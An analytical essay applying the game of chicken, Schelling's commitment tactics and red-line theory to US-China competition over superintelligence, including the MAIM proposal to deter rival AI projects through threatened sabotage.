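# Commitment tactics and the rationality of irrationality in great-power AI rivalry

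## The game of chicken and what the United States and China are contesting in AI

Chicken is a game in the mathematical sense, a situation in which one party's result depends on what another chooses. Each of two players most wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a 1950s dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve is the chicken. During the Cold War the game became a standard way to think about nuclear crises. Strategists including Daniel Ellsberg, Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn used it to argue that a government might do better in a crisis by giving up some control over events or by seeming irrational. Robert Jervis, who contributed to this work, later admitted that the advice ran against common sense, as Zagare and Slantchev recall in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*.

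The same reasoning may apply to the United States and China, which compete over advanced AI and may later compete over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether it applies depends on what each side stands to win and lose.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Suppose each side can hold back or press on. The payoffs below are illustrative and in arbitrary units, with A's listed first in each cell and B's second.

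| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **A presses on** | +10, −10 | −100, −100 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching alone. In two of chicken's three equilibria, one side presses on and the other holds back. The side that holds back loses 10, but it would lose 100 if it pressed on too. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 0 to +10 by pressing on while the other holds back. Zagare and Slantchev point out that Cold War theorists therefore had to explain why the superpowers had not fought. Schelling's answer was that both sides feared an escalation that neither could control, so even a small challenge carried some chance of war.

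In the remaining equilibrium, each side leaves its choice to chance. If the rival presses on with probability *q*, holding back gives an average payoff of −10*q*, and pressing on gives 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.1, so if each side presses on with probability 10%, neither can improve its average payoff by changing its strategy. They collide 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), both hold back 81% of the time, and each wins alone 9% of the time. The average payoff is −1 for each, slightly worse than the 0 each would get if both held back.

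Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, works through a crisis with milder stakes, where a one-sided result is worth 1 to the winner and -1 to the loser, and disaster is worth -5 to each. In the mixed equilibrium, each side escalates 20% of the time and disaster follows 4% of the time. Slantchev treats this equilibrium as the reasonable prediction for a real crisis. Governments do not choose at random, so a more natural reading is that the percentages describe how unsure each side is about the other.

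### Critical risk

How sure does a government have to be that its rival will yield before pressing on makes sense? Game theorists label the four payoffs as follows:

- *T* (temptation) is the payoff for pressing on while the rival holds back: +10.
- *R* (reward) is the payoff when both hold back: 0.
- *S* (the "sucker's payoff") goes to a side that holds back while the rival presses on: −10.
- *P* (punishment) is the payoff when both press on: −100.

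Pressing on gains *T* − *R* if the rival yields. Holding back saves *S* − *P* if the rival does not. Pressing on is therefore the better choice as long as (1 − *q*)(*T* − *R*) is larger than *q*(*S* − *P*). Solving for *q* gives the critical risk, the probability that the rival will not yield above which yielding is one's own better choice:

$$\frac{T-R}{(T-R)+(S-P)} = \frac{10}{10+90} = 10\%$$

A side should press on if it puts the chance that its rival is stubborn at 5%, and yield if it puts that chance at 15%. A threat can therefore work without being close to certain, as long as it raises the rival's estimate of that chance above the rival's own critical risk.

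The critical risk depends on what people believe about the stakes. If a collision were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the critical risk would drop to 1%. If a government came to believe that the winner in AI takes nearly everything, so that winning was worth +50 and losing −50, its critical risk would rise to 50%, even with the collision still at −100. People do reason this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

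Neither side can observe the other's payoffs directly. Robert Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) models a nuclear crisis with this uncertainty to give the concepts of critical risk and resolve a firmer basis. Resolve is the willingness to run risks and accept losses rather than yield.

### Two contests and two kinds of collision

The game can describe two different contests over AI. One is the race itself, in which each side either slows down to make its systems safe or races on. The collision is a catastrophe from unsafe AI, such as a system that its developers cannot control, and it can happen without anyone ordering it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% probability that a winner who raced brings on catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers. The −100 in the table is therefore best read as an average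 over possible outcomes, equivalent to a 15% chance of something valued at about −670.

The other contest is over sabotage. One side threatens to disable the other's AI project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centers, unless the project stops. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to do this to any rival that seeks a monopoly, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The side making the threat presses on by attacking, and its rival presses on by continuing the project. If both press on, the collision is a conflict between two nuclear-armed states.

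The AI race fits the game of chicken loosely. A driver who swerves is out of danger, but a country that slows down may still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a global disaster becomes possible as soon as one player deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can stand in for people at most cognitive work). Swerving is also a single act, whereas a government can slow one project and speed up another, and its rival may not be able to tell. Finally, both drivers know they could crash, but the two governments may disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible.

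Sabotage has different problems. The builder acts first and the saboteur responds, whereas in the table both sides choose at once. A quiet cyberattack might also delay a project without starting a war, and both sides would then have pressed on without a collision. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a state would be more likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

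### Threats, promises and credibility

Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes. A promise is a pledge to benefit an opponent who complies. Carrying out either is a burden for the maker, who has to do so when a threat fails or when a promise succeeds.

Deterrence uses such pledges to stop a rival from starting something, and compellence uses them to make it stop or undo something. Warning a rival not to begin a superintelligence project is deterrence, while demanding that it shut down a project already under way is compellence, which is usually harder. A state can make a deterrent threat and then wait as long as necessary, but a compellent threat needs a deadline because the rival can otherwise stall. During the Cuban missile crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Soviets he would wait for an answer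 until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this "exceedingly bad strategy" because the Soviets could have used the time to get their missiles working.

Credibility is the degree to which the other side believes that a threat or promise will be carried out. Some threats are credible from the start. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling writes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether those troops would defend France. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, explains why the structure of threats makes them hard to believe. The victim can comply or resist. If it resists, the threatener can accept the refusal or punish it, and punishing usually harms the punisher. With the payoffs above, a state that threatened sabotage and met a refusal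 would get −10 by backing down and −100 by attacking. Its rival can compare these payoffs too, and so has reason to doubt the threat.

### Where the two powers stand

As of December 2026, American companies have the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. The United States also restricts which advanced chips China may buy. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, cite repeated loosening of those controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chip under certain conditions, as evidence that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race. But the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", and the president has proclaimed that whoever wins AI, wins. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*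 notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech. Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. It is therefore not obvious that the game of chicken has a second player yet, and Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could draw China in.

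### Whether the race is chicken at all

Some analysts think the race is a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken. The two games differ only in the order of the two worst outcomes: in a prisoner's dilemma, holding back alone is worse than having both sides press on (W. W. Norton, *A Primer on Game Theory*). In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the advantage of being first outweighs the added danger of hurrying. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which presents AI models with strategic dilemmas, also classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and reserves chicken for brinkmanship, the tactic of pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that the case for racing rests on a prisoner's dilemma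 but dispute that the real situation is one. The distinction matters because commitment tactics work only on a rival who would rather yield than have both sides press on. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival does best by racing whatever the other side does, so a side that gives up its ability to stop doesn't make the rival yield and only changes its own chance of surviving.

Others see a stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to cooperate only if the other will. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue for this view in Fortune (2026), and Katzke and Futerman argue for a similar one, which they call a trust dilemma, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Formulas from Roussel and colleagues show how wide a range of conditions may produce a stag hunt. For two equal powers in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence,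 pausing is the better response to a rival's pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only when catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, and a commitment to race backfires because it gives the rival a reason to race too.

The AI race is a game of chicken only if the second country to race adds more danger than the first. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the shared danger is the same whether one country races or both do, so joining a race adds no danger and always improves a country's odds. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer increased the danger, and their payoffs can be extended to show how. Let *g* be the average gain from racing while the other side does not, *c* the danger that the first racer creates, and *d* the further danger that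 a second one adds. Racing alone is tempting only if *g* is greater than *c*, and yielding to a committed racer is sensible only if *d* is greater than *g*. Chicken requires both, so *d* must be greater than *c*.

That is possible. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, while two countries in a close race could not. But if most of the danger lies in building superintelligence at all, one country racing alone creates nearly all of it, and its rival gains little by dropping out. The sabotage contest meets the condition more easily, because war results only if the builder refuses to stop and the attacker goes ahead.

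## How giving up one's own options can make a rival yield

In a game of chicken, each side has reason to doubt the other's threat to press on. Schelling argued that a side can make its threat believable by removing its own ability to yield. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ..." The essay later became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

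The classic example is burning bridges. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat if the enemy keeps coming, so the enemy has a reason to keep coming. If the army burns the bridge, it can only fight, and the enemy has to decide whether it wants that fight. In Kahn's version, a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window. The New Statesman mentions this move, along with feigned drunkenness, as behavior that the logic of the game encouraged. Kahn called the wider class of tactics the "rationality of irrationality", which he defines, in a passage collected by the Hudson Institute, by the rational advantage to be gained from irrational conduct or from the expectation of it. The driver without a steering wheel doesn't have to be irrational, or even seem so, because he can't swerve even if he wants to.

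### What a commitment does to the payoffs

Suppose that A, in the payoff table for chicken, gives up the ability to hold back, and B sees it happen. Only one row of the table is left:

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A presses on** | +10, −10 | −100, −100 |

B now chooses between −10 and −100, so it holds back. This eliminates the equilibrium in which A yields and the one in which both sides randomize. A gets +10, compared with an average of −1 when both sides randomized. A is better off with fewer options entirely because B behaves differently.

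This version suits the race, where A commits to racing unconditionally. A threat of sabotage needs a conditional commitment, because a builder that would be attacked whatever it did would have no reason to stop. The threatening state has to bind itself to attack if the project continues and to refrain if it ends. Schelling makes the same point about the threat "One more step and I shoot", which works only if the other person believes that standing still will save him.

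The tactic works if the move is hard to reverse, the rival sees and understands it, it comes before the rival's own commitment, and the rival can still yield and would rather do so. It can fail if any of these conditions is not met.

### The move must be hard to reverse

Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but wants it for 16,000. The seller knows this and can hold out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. A price of 17,000 would now cost him 22,000, so he would rather walk away. A seller who prefers 16,000 dollars to no sale has to accept. But the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third person refuses, the seller can sell for 16,000, and the third person gets nothing.

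The penalty for backing down also has to be large enough to make yielding worse for A than refusing. If B presses on, A gets −10 by yielding, before any penalty, and −100 by refusing, so the penalty has to be more than 90. A penalty of 50 would reduce the payoff for yielding only to −60, and B could safely press on. Governments usually stake something less definite, such as their reputation, and the rival has to guess how much that is worth to them.

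Vague commitments leave a way out too. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments had some obligation toward the whole city, but its vagueness let them interpret it as not requiring force. Schelling thinks the Soviets probably anticipated this. A commitment also has to hold after the threat has failed to deter, when carrying it out serves no immediate purpose and both sides would like to find a way to avoid it.

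### The rival must see and understand it

If A throws away its steering wheel in secret, B has no reason to change course. If B still drives straight 10% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, A's average payoff stays at −1, but A can no longer swerve if it sees B driving straight.

In 1950, China tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans missed the warning, misunderstood it or didn't believe it. China then sent its army in secretly, which gave it surprise on the battlefield but, as Schelling points out, no prospect of deterring anyone. He thinks the United Nations forces might have been content to stop where they were if the Chinese had entered early and conspicuously. A state that threatens to sabotage an AI project faces a similar choice between secrecy and deterrence. Revealing how it could get into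 a rival's data center would make the threat more believable but would also help the rival keep it out.

### It must come before the rival's own commitment

Schelling also imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Whoever first makes an offer with those words wins, because the other person can only take it or leave it. But if people bargain by letter, and a promise binds its author on signing, before the other person knows about it, a buyer and a seller may bind themselves to incompatible terms, and no sale takes place. Governments that make plans in secret face much the same problem.

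If B has already thrown away its steering wheel, A would only increase its own loss from 10 to 100 by doing the same. The best defense against a threat is therefore to act before anyone makes it, or to give up control over the thing demanded. Some trucks in the 1950s carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, so there was no point in threatening him.

Giving up one's own options favors whoever is already in place. A driver who has parked across a road can win by doing nothing. Another driver who threatens a collision to force him out has to approach too fast to stop in time, while still leaving him enough time to move. In the sabotage contest, a builder whose AI project is already running is in the parked driver's position.

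### The rival must be able to yield, and prefer to

Protesters have stopped bulldozers by lying down in front of them. Schelling notes that the threat becomes fully credible when the bulldozer can stop more quickly than the protester can get out of its way, since only the operator can then prevent bloodshed. If the bulldozer couldn't stop in time either, the protester would die. The Greek commander Xenophon used the same principle when he placed his troops with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack. When he had to attack a hill himself, he left its defenders a way to escape.

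The rival must also prefer yielding over colliding, which it would not do in a prisoner's dilemma. If B thought that losing the AI race would cost it its independence, and valued that loss at −150, it would press on even against a fully committed A, and the two would collide. They would also collide if A demanded something B could not do. For example, a government that stopped a secret AI project might be unable to prove it.

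### Threats that leave something to chance

B's critical risk is 10%, so B will hold back if the chance that A won't yield is even slightly above 10%. Schelling (1960) developed a tactic from this kind of reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* and called it "the threat that leaves something to chance".

The 10% figure assumes that A leaves its whole choice to chance, so A usually holds back even when B does. With an 11% chance of pressing on, A's average payoff is only 1.1. A can do better by pressing on from the start and leaving to chance only whether it swerves if B refuses to yield. B then has to choose between a certain loss of 10 and a gamble between +10 and −100, and it should yield if the chance of a collision is above about 18%. Schelling's formula for the smallest sufficient chance, 1/(1 + *X*), gives the same result. *X* is what the target loses, compared with yielding, if it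 is punished for defiance, divided by what it gains if it is not, which here is 90/20, or 4.5.

The main advantage of a partial commitment is that A loses less on average if it has misjudged B. If A has accepted a 20% chance of collision and B refuses to yield, A's average payoff is −28, compared with −100 under a full commitment. Schelling's example is a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If the enemy goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that both sides avoid that war. But the enemy also faces a smaller risk, so the threat puts less pressure on it to yield.

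The chance of disaster has to be partly outside the threatener's control, arising from something like a false alarm, a misunderstanding or an officer acting without orders. A government that says it may attack has admitted that it may not, and its rival will expect it to back down if it has a free choice. Schelling describes a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up dangerously and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat until the car speeds up, and from then on they could both die before he has time to comply. Even a successful threat of this kind exposes the person making it to some danger.

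The Cuban missile crisis is the standard historical example. In McDermott's summary of the theory, the American naval quarantine pressured the Soviets by raising the possibility of shooting. Neither leader chose the risks that followed, when one American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and another was shot down over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Nikita Khrushchev proved less willing than John F. Kennedy to tolerate the danger. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) modeled the crisis numerically, and their results suggest that it came very close to the brink. Kahn described escalation in general as a "competition in risk-taking" (quoted in The New York Review of Books' review of *On Escalation*).

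### How a rival gets around a commitment

One way to get around a threat is to advance in small steps, which Schelling calls "salami tactics". His example is a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts to wade, and never does anything clearly different from what he was doing a moment before. The tactic works especially well when the only punishment threatened is a very large one. For example, no government would start a war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered across its border. AI projects seem well suited to the tactic, because a developer can add chips, lengthen a training run or hand a little more of its research to AI systems, and no single step need look decisive.

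The threatener can respond by dividing up the punishment too. Small penalties for small violations are easier to believe, and the first few show that more will follow. The threatener can also threaten to punish visible preparations for a violation. Schelling suggests that a man who intends to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it, even though being near the dog does no harm. Where the limits can't be made precise, a reputation for sometimes overreacting may help, though it also makes an unintended clash more likely.

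A rival may also be able to get around a commitment by handing the decision back to the side that made it. In accident law, the "last clear chance" belongs to whoever was last able to prevent the accident, and a commitment is an attempt to leave that chance to the rival. According to one story, Khrushchev remarked that Berlin was not worth a war to the West, and someone reminded him that it was not worth one to him either. He replied that the West would be the one that had to cross a frontier. A government building superintelligence could say much the same to a rival considering sabotage, since the rival would have to strike first and the government would only have to keep building.

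A rival can also apply a kind of pressure that the commitment doesn't cover. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes and announced that they would treat any effort to remove them as a hostile act. Rather than try to remove them, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it did.

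### When yielding brings no safety: the Suicide Region model

In an AI race, yielding may not make the rival any safer. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first released in December 2025, examines an extreme case. Two countries are close to deploying AGI. The leader deploys first and the follower does not deploy, and their payoffs are:

$$L = (1-s)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

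$$F = s\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Here *V* is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each country, *I* is the leader's investment and *s* is the follower's share of the benefits. A country prefers to lead if *L* is greater than *F*. *L* − *F* is (1 − 2*s*)π*V* − *I*, which doesn't contain *D*. Both countries suffer the catastrophe whichever causes it, so its size doesn't affect whether they would rather lead or follow.

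Suppose that AGI's value, *V*, is 100, AGI is safe with 80% probability, the investment is 10, the follower gains nothing, and each country's loss in a catastrophe, *D*, is 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200. If *D* is 10,000 instead, the payoffs are −1,930 and −2,000. Leading is better by 70 in both cases, although both countries would be better off if nobody deployed. The model's "suicide region" is the range of *V* in which a country would deploy first even though it expected to lose by doing so. When *D* is 1,000, this range runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and a larger *D* raises the upper end.

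A nuclear standoff is different, because a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive if its rival is also deterred. The more destructive the war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. In the AGI model, staying out of the race brings no such protection, so a rival's commitment to race gives a country no safety reason to yield.

This result assumes, among other things, that the rival will deploy if you don't. The model takes the rival's acceleration as given, so it can't rule out that a threat would change it. It allows safety to improve with more research time, but it compares leading and following at the same moment and leaves out what both countries would gain by waiting together.

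The model also assumes, as Abraham and colleagues do, that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. A country that joins the race can then expect at most 60 − 0.3*D*, even if certain to deploy first, while one that stays out can expect −0.2*D*. Staying out is better whenever *D* is above 600. Under this assumption, a larger catastrophe does deter a country from joining its rival in the race, so a commitment to race can make the rival yield.

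Winning also has to bring a large advantage. If the two countries would share the benefits of safe AGI equally, neither would have a reason to deploy first. *D* cancels only if each country thinks the other's AGI would be as safe as its own, and both would suffer equally from a catastrophe. A country that thinks its own AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe has an extra reason to race, the model's "saviour premium", which is worth 0.1*D* and so grows with the size of the catastrophe. By the same formula, a country that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have a reason to stand aside that also grew with the size of the catastrophe.

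A threat of sabotage works differently, because a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys doesn't cancel out. In the model, a country deploys more slowly if it would forfeit money for deploying unsafely. An attack on the builder's data centers would be the same kind of penalty, and the builder could avoid it by stopping.

### How devices in AI rivalry compare

The ratings below are judgments based on how each device works.

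| Device | Hard to reverse? | Seen and understood? | Ahead of the rival's commitment? | Can the rival yield, and would it prefer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line against a superintelligence project | Partly; backing down costs reputation | The statement is; the exact threshold may not be | Only if declared before the project is well under way | Yes, if stopping reliably prevents the attack |
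| Automatic response | Yes, if nobody can switch it off | Doubtful; hard to prove to an outsider | Possible | Yes, if it cannot go off by mistake |
| Spending on AI data centers | Partly; the money is gone, but the owner can still slow down | Spending is visible; its purpose is less clear | Doubtful; both sides are building | Doubtful; yielding may bring little safety |
| Seeming irrational | No; a leader can drop the act | Seen, but perhaps not believed | Possible, but the rival can do the same | Depends on the threat it supports |
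| Professed indifference to AI catastrophe | No; words are easy to take back | Heard, but perhaps not believed | Possible, but the rival can do the same | Doubtful; yielding may bring little safety |
| Chip export controls | Weakly; governments can loosen them | Yes; the rules are public | Partly; they are in force, but China is already building AI | Unclear unless the controls come with a specific demand |

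## Declared red lines on a rival's superintelligence project

A red line is a threshold that a government declares in advance, with a stated or implied response if a rival crosses it. A leader can easily declare one, so the rival has to judge whether that leader would really act. The most developed proposal for red lines in the AI rivalry is MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to monopolize superintelligence.

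### What a red line has to specify

A government that draws a red line has to decide what act it forbids, how it would detect that act, how it would respond, and what it would do if the rival complied. American policy toward Taiwan covers the first two fairly well. The forbidden act is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, which would be obvious. The United States deliberately leaves its own response vague.

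David Abecassis uses this example in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He lists seven conditions for a red line to work. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the threatener must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The rival must believe that the threatener has both the means and the will to respond. The response must harm the rival more than crossing the line would benefit it, and the rival must weigh such harms and benefits. None of the seven covers how the threatener treats a rival that complies, although a rival has no reason to comply with a threat if it will be punished anyway.

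### How audience costs are meant to bind a leader

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for backing down from a public threat. Political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) made them central to the study of crises. A public threat puts the leader's standing at stake, so a rival has more reason to believe it. Fearon later called this "tying hands", because the leader suffers the damage only if he backs down. He contrasted it with sinking costs, which a leader incurs in advance whatever happens.

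The penalty for backing down may have to be very large. With the payoffs in the table for chicken, a leader whose threat has failed would prefer to attack only if the penalty were more than 90. A smaller penalty matters only if the leader already has other reasons to attack, or if the rival can't tell how large the penalty is.

Survey experiments suggest that audience costs exist. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz described a hypothetical crisis to American respondents. Some read that the president stayed out of it, and others that the president threatened to use force and then didn't. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made an empty threat, and their disapproval grew with the level of escalation. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that the penalty shrank when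 the president justified backing down by citing new information.

Historical studies are less favorable. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard concluded in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders avoid unambiguous threats to stay flexible, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises for *Audience Costs* (2012) and found little sign that the mechanism decided any of them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that democracies' threats are no more effective than those of other states, although they should be if voters bind leaders. The record may understate audience costs, though, because a leader whom the public would punish severely for bluffing has reason not to bluff.

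China's leaders may face audience costs even though they don't answer to voters. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that an autocrat can make binding threats if other members of the elite can remove him.

A red line on AI research seems to bind a leader only weakly. A leader who wanted to back down could say that the first intelligence reports were wrong, or that the rival's system was less capable than feared, and few people outside the government could contradict him. Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that leaders dislike rigid commitments. He sees abundant examples from the past decade of American and Russian leaders failing to carry out such threats.

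### The trigger and the ladder in MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence project. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't. Their main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research fully autonomously rather than assisting people. Such a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and people would have little oversight of what the AI systems were building.

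The response escalates in steps, from espionage to find out what the rival is doing, to covert sabotage of the project, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The builder can back down at any step, and the threatening state shows its resolve by escalating. Hendrycks and his coauthors also want governments to discuss where the lines are, build data centers far from cities, and let each other inspect them. They ask states not to harden their AI projects heavily against attack, because that could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

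The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Answering critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a rival's project, whereas under MAD it strikes back after an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program.

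### Seeing the line in time

Abecassis thinks fully autonomous research is the wrong place for a red line because it comes so late. Some people expect recursive self-improvement to move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond, and it may have no clear beginning. AI systems speed up AI research a little more with each generation, so a builder can advance by the small steps that Schelling called salami tactics. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make autonomous research possible doesn't solve the problem, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. A foreign government also has to judge these capabilities from a distance, when developers themselves can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do and keep improving models after the main training run.

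Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a government could make when watching for a rival's superintelligence project. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, take this for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might watch the chips and data centers and miss a better algorithm. Arnold's example of the second mistake is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

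Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, which would leave a rival plenty of time. If it were faster, they argue, inspections could support earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety. Abecassis had already objected to a version of this argument, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. The objection was that a state that can't see whether a rival has crossed the line needs the inspections before it can make the threat.

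A slow recursion would help with timing but not with detection. Assisted research differs from autonomous research largely in how much an AI company's staff still do, which satellite images can't show. Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which are easier to detect. But such a line would forbid a great deal of ordinary commercial AI, so a rival would lose more by respecting it.

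### Precise and ambiguous lines

Mueller notes that an explicit red line can be more credible, but it also lets a rival safely come right up to it. A vaguer threat might keep the rival further away. Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity on these grounds. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney offers a similar example. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but he thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

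Neither example is strong evidence about red lines on AI. A rival may have left the power grid alone because it had little to gain from a blackout in peacetime. A blackout is also a sudden event that everyone notices, whereas an AI project can advance gradually.

Suppose a builder needs ten more steps to reach superintelligence, and each step carries a 3% chance of provoking an attack that leads to war. The chance of war over all ten steps is about 26%. With the payoffs in the table for chicken (+10 for finishing, −10 for stopping and −100 for war), the builder should stop if the remaining risk is above about 18%, so it would not begin. But if it had already taken four steps without an attack, the remaining risk would be about 17%, and it should continue. A vague threat with the same risk at every step can therefore deter a builder from starting a project but fail to stop one already under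 way.

The risk has to rise as the project advances, and a ladder of escalation is one way to make it rise. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a rival to learn from the lower rungs where the line is if talks haven't made it clear. They also accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example of a threshold from which a rival would learn nothing useful.

### Attribution, effect and the will to attack

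In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD and find that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim would know who launched it and could expect to hit back. Sabotage might be hard to trace and might not work, and the builder could repair a damaged data center or move its training elsewhere.

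Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are standards for a threat of retaliation, and MAIM doesn't involve one. A builder that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever makes it fail. This is a good answer as far as prevention goes, but they also want the early attacks to send a message, which won't get through if the builder mistakes sabotage for an ordinary breakdown or blames the wrong country. Covert action suits a state that only wants to slow its rival down, but one that wants the rival to stop has to let it know who is acting and why.

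Abecassis distinguishes denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from punishment, which makes the builder worse off even if the project succeeds. He expects sabotage only to delay a project, because developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress at a slower pace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage could work because large data centers are hard to hide, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block supply chains for months or years. These points support a long delay better than a permanent halt, but they think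 a delay of some years would be enough if governments used it to agree on something more stable.

The attacker must also accept the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which China would have to consider before attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as an example of ambiguity working. If the threat is as effective as they believe, it should also help deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

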